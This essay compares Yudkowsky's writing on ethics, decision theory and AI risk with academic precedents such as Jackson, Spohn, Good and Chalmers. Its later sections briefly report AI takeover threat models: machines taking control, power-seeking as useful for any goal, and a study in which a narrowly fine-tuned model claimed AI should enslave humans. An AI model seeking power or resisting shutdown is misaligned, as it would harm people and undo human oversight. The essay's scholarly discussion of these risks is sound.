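In his 2008 essays on ethics, Yudkowsky holds that people who ask whether an act is right are asking one particular question, although nobody can state it in full. The question covers happiness, fairness, freedom and much else, together with the ways people revise their views when they learn new facts or hear new arguments. An act is right if the answer to that question recommends it. If a pill made everyone want to commit murder, murder would still be wrong, because the pill would change which question people cared about without changing the answer to the one they ask now. He also imagines a species that cares only about sorting pebbles into heaps whose sizes turn out to be prime numbers. In his view, these creatures are not mistaken about morality, because they are not asking about it.

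Jackson's theory, moral functionalism, which he developed with Philip Pettit, goes as follows in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998):

1. Collect people's everyday moral beliefs. Some connect plain facts to verdicts, such as that hurting someone for fun is wrong. Others connect moral ideas to each other, or connect a verdict to a motive for acting on it.
2. Imagine that people debate these beliefs until no further criticism would change them. Jackson calls the result mature folk morality.
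3. Remove the moral words, leaving blanks. Rightness is whatever property fits the blank where "right" used to be.

Jackson argued that rightness must be a property people could in principle describe without moral words, because two acts alike in every non-moral respect cannot differ morally. Like Yudkowsky, he takes the meaning of "right" from a large body of human judgment, improves that judgment by reflection, and does not assume that the world contains any special moral substance.

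Peter Railton's theory is less close. He explains what is good for a person by asking what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, but is dehydrated and would get worse if he drank it. If Lonnie knew this, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. Railton treats moral rightness in a similar way, from a point of view that counts everyone's interests equally. This resembles coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for what a powerful AI should do. But if the pill changed what even fully informed people wanted, Railton's standard could change too, whereas Yudkowsky's would not.

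In an interview that John Baez published in March 2011, Yudkowsky had already described his metaethics as closest to "analytic descriptivism or moral functionalism", both of which are names for Jackson's position. Yudkowsky said the interview took place months before Muehlhauser's first post. He also used Jackson's phrase "mature folk morality" for part of what he would want a very powerful AI to act on. He said he had worked out the position without studying that area of philosophy and looked up the names afterwards.

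His choice of names is good evidence that the likeness is real, because he had the most reason to deny it. By the time of *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, he was less willing to grant it. He wrote there that he didn't know of the same view stated in more academic language, and that he wasn't sure Muehlhauser had understood his essays on ethics, though he blamed his own exposition for that. This is consistent with his earlier statement, because the theory nearest to his could still differ from it.

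Jackson and Yudkowsky argue in quite different ways. Jackson, whose book is subtitled *A Defence of Conceptual Analysis*, works out what people's judgments about cases commit them to. This method is related to the one Muehlhauser had criticized in his 2011 post. Yudkowsky started from the problem of specifying a goal for a machine, and thought of moral judgment as something a brain computes. Jackson is therefore a precedent for Yudkowsky's conclusion but not for his method. He is also an awkward example for Muehlhauser, who wanted to place Less Wrong in Quine's movement, because Jackson is one of the best-known defenders of conceptual analysis, which Quine's followers distrust.

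Objections to Jackson's conclusion still apply to Yudkowsky's. In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons described a planet called Moral Twin Earth. Its people use the word "right" to praise acts and to guide their own, as people on Earth do, but their use of it depends on a different property. Most readers feel that people on the two planets would disagree about what is right. A theory like Jackson's or Yudkowsky's seems to imply that they would only mean different things by the word. Yudkowsky accepts this for the pebble sorters, which is easy because sorting pebbles is so unlike morality, but it is much harder to accept for people who argue about promises and cruelty.

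The same difficulty could arise among humans. Jackson expected moral debate to converge but allowed that it might not, in which case people who ended up with different moral views would mean different things by "right". Yudkowsky also needs people to be similar enough to mean the same thing by the word.

### Decisions: Spohn

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the person to take only that one, and left it empty otherwise. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

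| Choice | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) take both boxes anyway. Under CDT, one should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and nothing a person does now can change that. Taking both boxes therefore adds $1,000, whatever the chance that the million is there.

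The averages in the table can't settle the matter alone, because acting on a correlation is sometimes foolish. If smoking were harmless but a gene caused both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, smokers would get cancer more often, yet quitting would protect nobody. Defenders of CDT say that taking one box is the same mistake as quitting smoking to avoid cancer in this example. Anyone who disagrees has to explain how the predictor differs from the gene.

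Spohn had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he explained why he had changed his mind while remaining, as he saw it, a causal decision theorist. He now thought the usual defence of two-boxing, that the predictor rewards irrationality, sounded "self-pitying". His solution uses causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. The usual graph for Newcomb's problem has nodes for the act and the prediction, with no arrow from the act to the prediction. Spohn adds a node for the decision, meaning the beliefs and desires that end in an intention to act. Muehlhauser called this an intention node. Arrows run from it to both the act and the prediction, because the predictor is good at detecting what kind of decision someone makes. Deciding to take one box therefore causes the predictor, 99 times in 100, to put the million in it. The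 decision comes before both the prediction and the act, so the graph involves no backward causation.

Spohn compares this with a third smoking story, in which the desire to smoke causes cancer by a separate route. A person who knew that would have good reason not to have the desire. An earlier philosopher, Ellery Eells, also put the decision in the graph, but he supposed that an unknown factor caused both the decision and the prediction. In that case, people who know their own decision learn nothing more about the prediction from their act, so they should take both boxes. Spohn makes the decision itself the common cause of the act and the prediction, and this small change leads him to recommend taking only one box.

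Timing is a problem for Spohn's account, because a person may hear of the game only after the predictor has moved. Spohn replies that a rational person was perhaps committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people have always believed that no polar bears live in Africa without ever having considered it. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

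Timeless decision theory (TDT) needs no early commitment. It is Yudkowsky's rule that one should choose as if fixing the output of the computation that makes the decision, wherever that computation runs. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. Someone who has inspected every transistor but has not worked out the product may think 669,186 and 669,168 equally likely, yet should still be almost certain that the two screens will match. The factory that made both calculators can't explain this remaining link, because the person already knows their complete physical starting state. Yudkowsky therefore adds a "logical node" for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen.

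Yudkowsky treats a decision as the output of a computation. In his example, the predictor copies Andy at 7 a.m., runs the copy to see what it chooses, and fills the box accordingly. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. His choice and the copy's are outputs of the same computation, so in the causal diagram an arrow runs from a single logical node to each. If the output is "one box", the box contains the million. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, the link is weaker, but taking one box still has the higher expected payoff, $990,000 against $11,000. Yudkowsky adds that a follower of causal decision theory who had watched a thousand such games would use the link to predict every other player's winnings, but would ignore it when making his own choice.

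Spohn and Yudkowsky both put the process of deciding into the graph, connect it to the prediction as well as the act, and choose by comparing the possible outcomes of that process. Spohn did this first, presenting a version of his paper in April 2003, six years before Yudkowsky published a summary of TDT on Less Wrong. According to Muehlhauser, people had discussed TDT for years before he and another forum member each came across Spohn's work in the summer of 2012.

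Muehlhauser overstated one similarity. He first wrote that both theories "sever" the causes of a decision, meaning that they delete the arrows leading into it. Yudkowsky objected that TDT doesn't do this. Muehlhauser had remembered the word from a whiteboard tutorial Yudkowsky gave. He checked his recording, found that Yudkowsky had said CDT severs and TDT "screens off", and added "screens off" to his post.

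One fact screens off another when knowing the first makes the second uninformative. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, his short summary, Yudkowsky keeps the arrows from a person's genes and upbringing but takes the starting state of the computation as known, so genes and upbringing give no further information about what the person will choose. He then intervenes on the output, the only part still unknown. Spohn, by contrast, deletes arrows into the act when he simplifies his larger graph to an ordinary one. Muehlhauser's first word was therefore right for Spohn and needed correcting only for Yudkowsky.

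The difference may be larger when two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, it receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other copy does, defecting pays $1,000 more, just as taking both boxes does.

In a graph of Spohn's kind, each copy has its own decision node, and neither decision causes the other. The decisions match because a programmer gave both copies the same code. Suppose each copy knows that code fully. By the rules for causal graphs that Spohn accepts, two effects of a fully known common cause are independent unless something else connects them, so there is no reason to cooperate. In Yudkowsky's graph, the logical node still connects the copies, as it connects the two calculators after the inspection. The output "cooperate" brings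 $1,000,000 and "defect" brings $1,000, so TDT favours cooperation.

It is uncertain whether the two theories differ here, because Spohn had a separate proposal for games. From 2003 he argued for what he called dependency equilibria, in which one player's choice can be evidence about the other's. These permit cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma, but they also permit mutual defection. A reader of Muehlhauser's 2012 post thought that Spohn had failed to make cooperation plausible because he lacked the ideas of a decision as an algorithm and of a logical correlation between two runs of it. The reader seems right about what TDT adds. Yudkowsky said in the same thread that other people had thought one should cooperate but could not formalize why, and that this did not amount to inventing TDT. He acknowledged the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as an informal forerunner. Yudkowsky's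 objection has some force for the prisoner's dilemma, but not for Newcomb's problem, for which Spohn had a formal theory.

Yudkowsky later cited Spohn. TDT's successor is functional decision theory, whose followers ask which output of their decision procedure would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares name Spohn's 2012 paper first in a list of six works with ideas "reminiscent" of theirs, although they also call their theory "entirely new". One of their examples departs further from Spohn than TDT's calculator example did. They imagine that humans and aliens at opposite ends of the universe have independently built machines to do the same sum. The answers would match even if the machines had no common cause.

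This is also the least finished part of their theory. A procedure can have only one output for a given input, so asking what would follow from a different output means reasoning about something logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this, and call it their theory's main drawback relative to CDT. Spohn avoids the problem because every arrow in his full graph stands for an ordinary cause, but he has to assume that people decide before the predictor does.

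## What precedents do for the credibility of AI risk arguments

The Singularity Institute asked for donations because of AI risk, so the precedents that mattered most to it were the ones for Yudkowsky's views on AI. In *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, Muehlhauser sorted them by how well Yudkowsky probably knew them:

- Yudkowsky had cited a 1947 story by Jack Williamson, in which robots protect people so thoroughly that they take away their freedom, a 1965 paper by the statistician I.J. Good, and a 1993 essay by the novelist Vernor Vinge.
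- He had probably read, but did not cite, works by Marvin Minsky, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Nick Bostrom and Hans Moravec from between 1984 and 1999.
- He had probably not read nine others, including a second paper by Good and a 1974 article by Laszlo Versenyi on whether robots can be moral.

Most later writers start from Good's 1965 paper. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and these could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations often leave out this condition, but AI risk is the worry that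 it won't be met.

The worry is older than Good's paper. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas, Muehlhauser quotes Alan Turing saying in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

The institute's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, credits Good in its first sentence, but some readers were still unaware of the debt. A commenter, Thomas, had thought that Friendly AI and "FOOM", the forum's word for a very sudden intelligence explosion, were Yudkowsky's own ideas. Others told him that Yudkowsky credits Bostrom with Friendly AI and that FOOM goes back to Good. Thomas replied that Good expected an explosion to follow from large improvements in many areas, whereas Yudkowsky thought the right program on an ordinary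 computer from 2000 would be enough. If that is a fair reading, Good is a precedent for the idea of machines improving machines, but not for the idea of one program suddenly overtaking everybody.

### Chalmers's version of the argument

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out Good's reasoning as premises and a conclusion. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

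1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line assumes that nothing stops intelligent beings from using their ability to build other intelligent beings. A nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead could stop them.

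For the first premise, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. For the second, he notes that engineers can usually improve a method once it works, though copying a human brain more accurately would not make the copy any cleverer. The third is Good's argument. It assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis.

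Whether machines that design better machines ever reach superintelligence depends on how large the gains are in each generation. Suppose superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers uses as an example. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth generation reaches that level. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no generation is ever more than about 21% above the starting point. Nothing in Good's passage, which Gizmodo calls a "simple and elegant proof", rules out the second case. Chalmers names diminishing returns as one way the thesis could fail.

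He also shows that the argument does not need a single quantity called intelligence, as long as some ability, such as programming, can be used to create more of itself and the abilities people care about increase with it.

Muehlhauser put Chalmers's paper on his 2011 list of useful philosophy, calling it a better organized and more compelling case than anyone at the Singularity Institute had made. Yudkowsky thought it was a great way to introduce academics to I. J. Good. But he said that most of the issues from his own debate with the economist Robin Hanson didn't fit into Chalmers's premises at all, which he saw as a sign of how much one has to simplify to get published. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about whether one AI project could race ahead of the rest of the world or many would advance together. Chalmers's conclusion can be true either way, but a single project racing ahead is much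 more dangerous, so Yudkowsky was right that something important was missing.

Muehlhauser replied that he had meant the best case made in a single place, and that Yudkowsky's scattered arguments went far beyond it. Yudkowsky later collected those arguments in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which opens with Good's paragraph and has sections on how local an explosion would be and on the minimum needed to start one.

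In 2012 these precedents could not make AI risk respectable the way compatibilism's many defenders made Less Wrong's view of free will respectable. Chalmers wrote that academics had largely ignored Good's article, and that most later discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at the institute's own workshops. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter called Chalmers's article the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the subject in a respected philosophy journal.

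### Newcomers and donors

In another 2012 post, Muehlhauser asked whether outsiders thought Less Wrong's approach to rationality was parochial. He considered it basically the mainstream approach in cognitive science, and he quoted a handbook chapter by Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, who treat rationality as consistency among a person's beliefs, degrees of belief and choices. If outsiders' misunderstanding was hurting the forum's credibility, he thought it would be fairly easy to correct.

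Several readers doubted this. One recognised plenty of mainstream cognitive science on the forum, but excluded its advocacy of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and its confident predictions of FOOM. Another said that no single position was very parochial, but that people found it weird to take all of them seriously at once. A third suspected that if anyone who thought Less Wrong parochial heard that cognitive scientists agreed with it, they would decide that cognitive science was parochial too.

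I think the first of these is the most damaging reply.

The precedents Muehlhauser cites from cognitive science support the part of Less Wrong that outsiders already found easiest to accept, but they add little credibility to its views on AI.

The same gap appears in a script that a commenter on *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* wrote for introducing newcomers to the forum. It mentions Daniel Kahneman, then the codebreakers Turing and Good, then Paul Glimcher and Kent Berridge, neuroscientists who study how complex human values are. It ends with the claim that programmers are unlikely to get a superintelligent machine to respect everything people care about. Glimcher and Berridge are good authorities on what brains value, but the conclusion about machines is the commenter's own. Another reader warned that people seldom read the works one name-drops, and that name-dropping seems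 pretentious in some circles.

Precedents could also cost the institute money. The commenter who had become less likely to read the Sequences also reported being a little less likely to donate. The commenter had thought there was at least some chance that the essays were full of new insights and that Less Wrong was far ahead of academia, but now thought this much less likely. The commenter who criticized Muehlhauser for not giving examples of originality said they mattered because donors could use the Sequences as evidence of Yudkowsky's talent for philosophy, and so judge how effective the institute would be.

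Someone replied that donors should care as much about whether Yudkowsky had absorbed the lessons he taught as about whether he had done original work. Another commenter, who had degrees in philosophy and psychology, urged the sceptical reader to try the Sequences. The commenter argued that finding the same material elsewhere would take a few hundred difficult books that the reader was never going to open, and that whether 30% or 60% of the essays was new, Yudkowsky had produced more original work than most people do in a lifetime. The commenter added that if the ideas were new to the reader, it made no difference whether Yudkowsky had copied them from Wikipedia. The reader agreed to try some of the essays.

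That answer suits a reader but not a donor, who was paying for work on unsolved problems. To a donor, it matters how Yudkowsky came to agree with earlier authors. Explaining Kahneman well shows a talent for teaching, while working out a decision theory much like Spohn's without knowing of it shows some ability to do research. A donor who treated both as merely "unoriginal" would have overlooked useful evidence of his abilities.

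### Whether agreement makes a view more credible

Thrasymachus, who had objected to Less Wrong treating free will as a closed question, thought that academic precedents made the forum look worse. He wrote that "inferior, not superior knowledge" better explained why the forum was more confident than the specialists. In his view, a question was decisively answered only if the answer satisfied reasonable people, and that required near unanimity among specialists.

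His main opponent objected that, on this standard, the first person to solve a problem could never claim to have solved it. He also asked why he should trust philosophers on free will when they tended to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He preferred the majority view among informed people with IQs above 130 who took one box. The first objection is fair, since someone can have a decisive argument before others accept it, though that person should be able to answer the standard objections. The second amounts to choosing experts because they agree with Less Wrong.

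David Bourget and Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and again in 2020. The figures leave out people who gave other answers, including those who were undecided or did not know the question well enough.

| Question | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Free will: compatibilism | 59% | 59% |
| Free will: libertarianism | 14% | 19% |
| Free will: there is none | 12% | 11% |
| Newcomb's problem: one box | 21% | 31% |
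| Newcomb's problem: two boxes | 31% | 39% |
| Mind: physicalism | 56% | 52% |
| Mind: non-physicalism | 27% | 32% |

The second survey covered a broader group, so small differences between the columns don't show that anyone changed their mind. Yudkowsky sides with the majority on free will and physicalism (the view that the mind is entirely physical), and with the smaller camp on Newcomb's problem. None of these majorities is large enough to treat the question as settled.

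The combination of positions in the Sequences is less odd than it might seem, because people who hold one of them often hold many of the others. According to *Naturalism*, 50% of all respondents to the 2009 survey identified as naturalists, but only 20% of specialists in the philosophy of religion did. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post noticed that you could predict most of the Sequences' positions by picking the views those specialists were unusually likely to reject. The main exception was taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

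The same commenter pointed out that a set of views is less likely to be true than any one of them. Suppose someone gives five views an 80% chance each. If the views are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 33%. If the truth of all five depends on naturalism, it could stay close to 80%. This is a good reason to doubt that everything in the Sequences is right, but it matters less for AI risk, because that argument doesn't need most of its views. Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so a reader can accept his premises without agreeing with him about consciousness. The argument doesn't require a view on free will or quantum physics either. But it has several premises of its own. Someone who gave each of Chalmers's three an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give his conclusion about 51%, and would still have to ask whether the resulting machine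 would be dangerous.

Agreement between two people is stronger evidence when they reached the conclusion separately than when one persuaded the other. Many of the AI precedents are not separate. Good had worked with Turing during the war. Vinge's 1993 essay quotes Good, and a commenter who answered Thomas said that Yudkowsky learned of the singularity from Vinge's fiction. Chalmers had been interested in such ideas since he was a student, but he says that an invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit, the institute's conference, spurred him to think further about them. He thanks Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar, both from the institute, for comments on his paper. His analysis is valuable because he exposes the assumptions, but his agreement does not independently confirm Yudkowsky's conclusions.

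Even the works Yudkowsky hadn't read may share a source with his writing. He said that the spirit of Less Wrong came from scientists and "the better class of science fiction", and noted that the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby had grown up on some of the same novels. John W. Campbell published a story about machines designing better machines in 1932, and a person can absorb an idea like that without seeing the academic paper that states it.

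Muehlhauser's own experience is a better example of a separate route. He recalled telling Anna Salamon that when he first read about the intelligence explosion, he saw at once that it would be disastrous by default, because human values are so complex. She seemed surprised and asked whether he had read Joshua Greene. He had, but he said a much larger body of work in ethics and moral psychology had convinced him. He got the premise that human values are complex from academic reading unrelated to Yudkowsky, but he did not get the idea of an intelligence explosion that way.

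Agreement is also a poor guide to when advanced AI will arrive. Chalmers notes that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and that in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped.

### AI risk arguments after the Sequences

In 2012, someone who distrusted Yudkowsky would still have met much of the case for AI risk through him or people he knew, but that is no longer true. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within three decades at 10% to 20%. One of his main reasons comes from his own field. Identical copies of a neural network can each learn something different and then share it by combining their changes, which human brains cannot do. Hinton's warning is better independent support than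 Chalmers's paper, although he also uses the older argument that gaining control would help a machine achieve almost any goal. Experts still disagree, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, rejects the danger.

Critics have concentrated on the proportionality thesis. In "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that Chalmers and Bostrom give too little support for the growth they assume. Ideas become harder to find, and keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips took about eighteen times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. One slow step can also hold up a whole process, however fast the others become. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought in 2025, accept that ideas get harder to find and ask whether AI researchers could multiply fast enough to make up for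 it. A software explosion could occur if each doubling of research effort more than doubled how efficiently programs use computing power. Based on past data, they judged this plausible but very uncertain. Neither side's argument depends on the Sequences, and better measurements could show which is closer to the truth.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to a different step of the argument. They argue that what matters is how much power people give to machines, not how intelligent they are, and that ordinary safeguards and the slow spread of new technology leave people room to keep control. If they are right, someone could accept Chalmers's conclusion and still doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe.

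There is now also experimental evidence on whether training produces the goals developers want, which readers can weigh without an opinion on Yudkowsky. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, including claims that AI should enslave humans, to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers. The result shows that training for one narrow task can change a model's behaviour in ways its trainers did not ask for, though it does not show that such a model would try to take power.

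Some arguments still rely on ideas that he spread. One is that a sufficiently advanced AI will act as if maximising a single consistent measure of value, because otherwise others could exploit it. Suppose an AI slightly prefers A+ to A but has no preference between either of them and B. It might swap A+ for B, then B for A, and end up worse off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has pointed out that the AI can keep this gap in its preferences without being exploited if it refuses any option worse than one it has already given up. Thornley has proposed using such gaps to build AI that does not resist being switched off.
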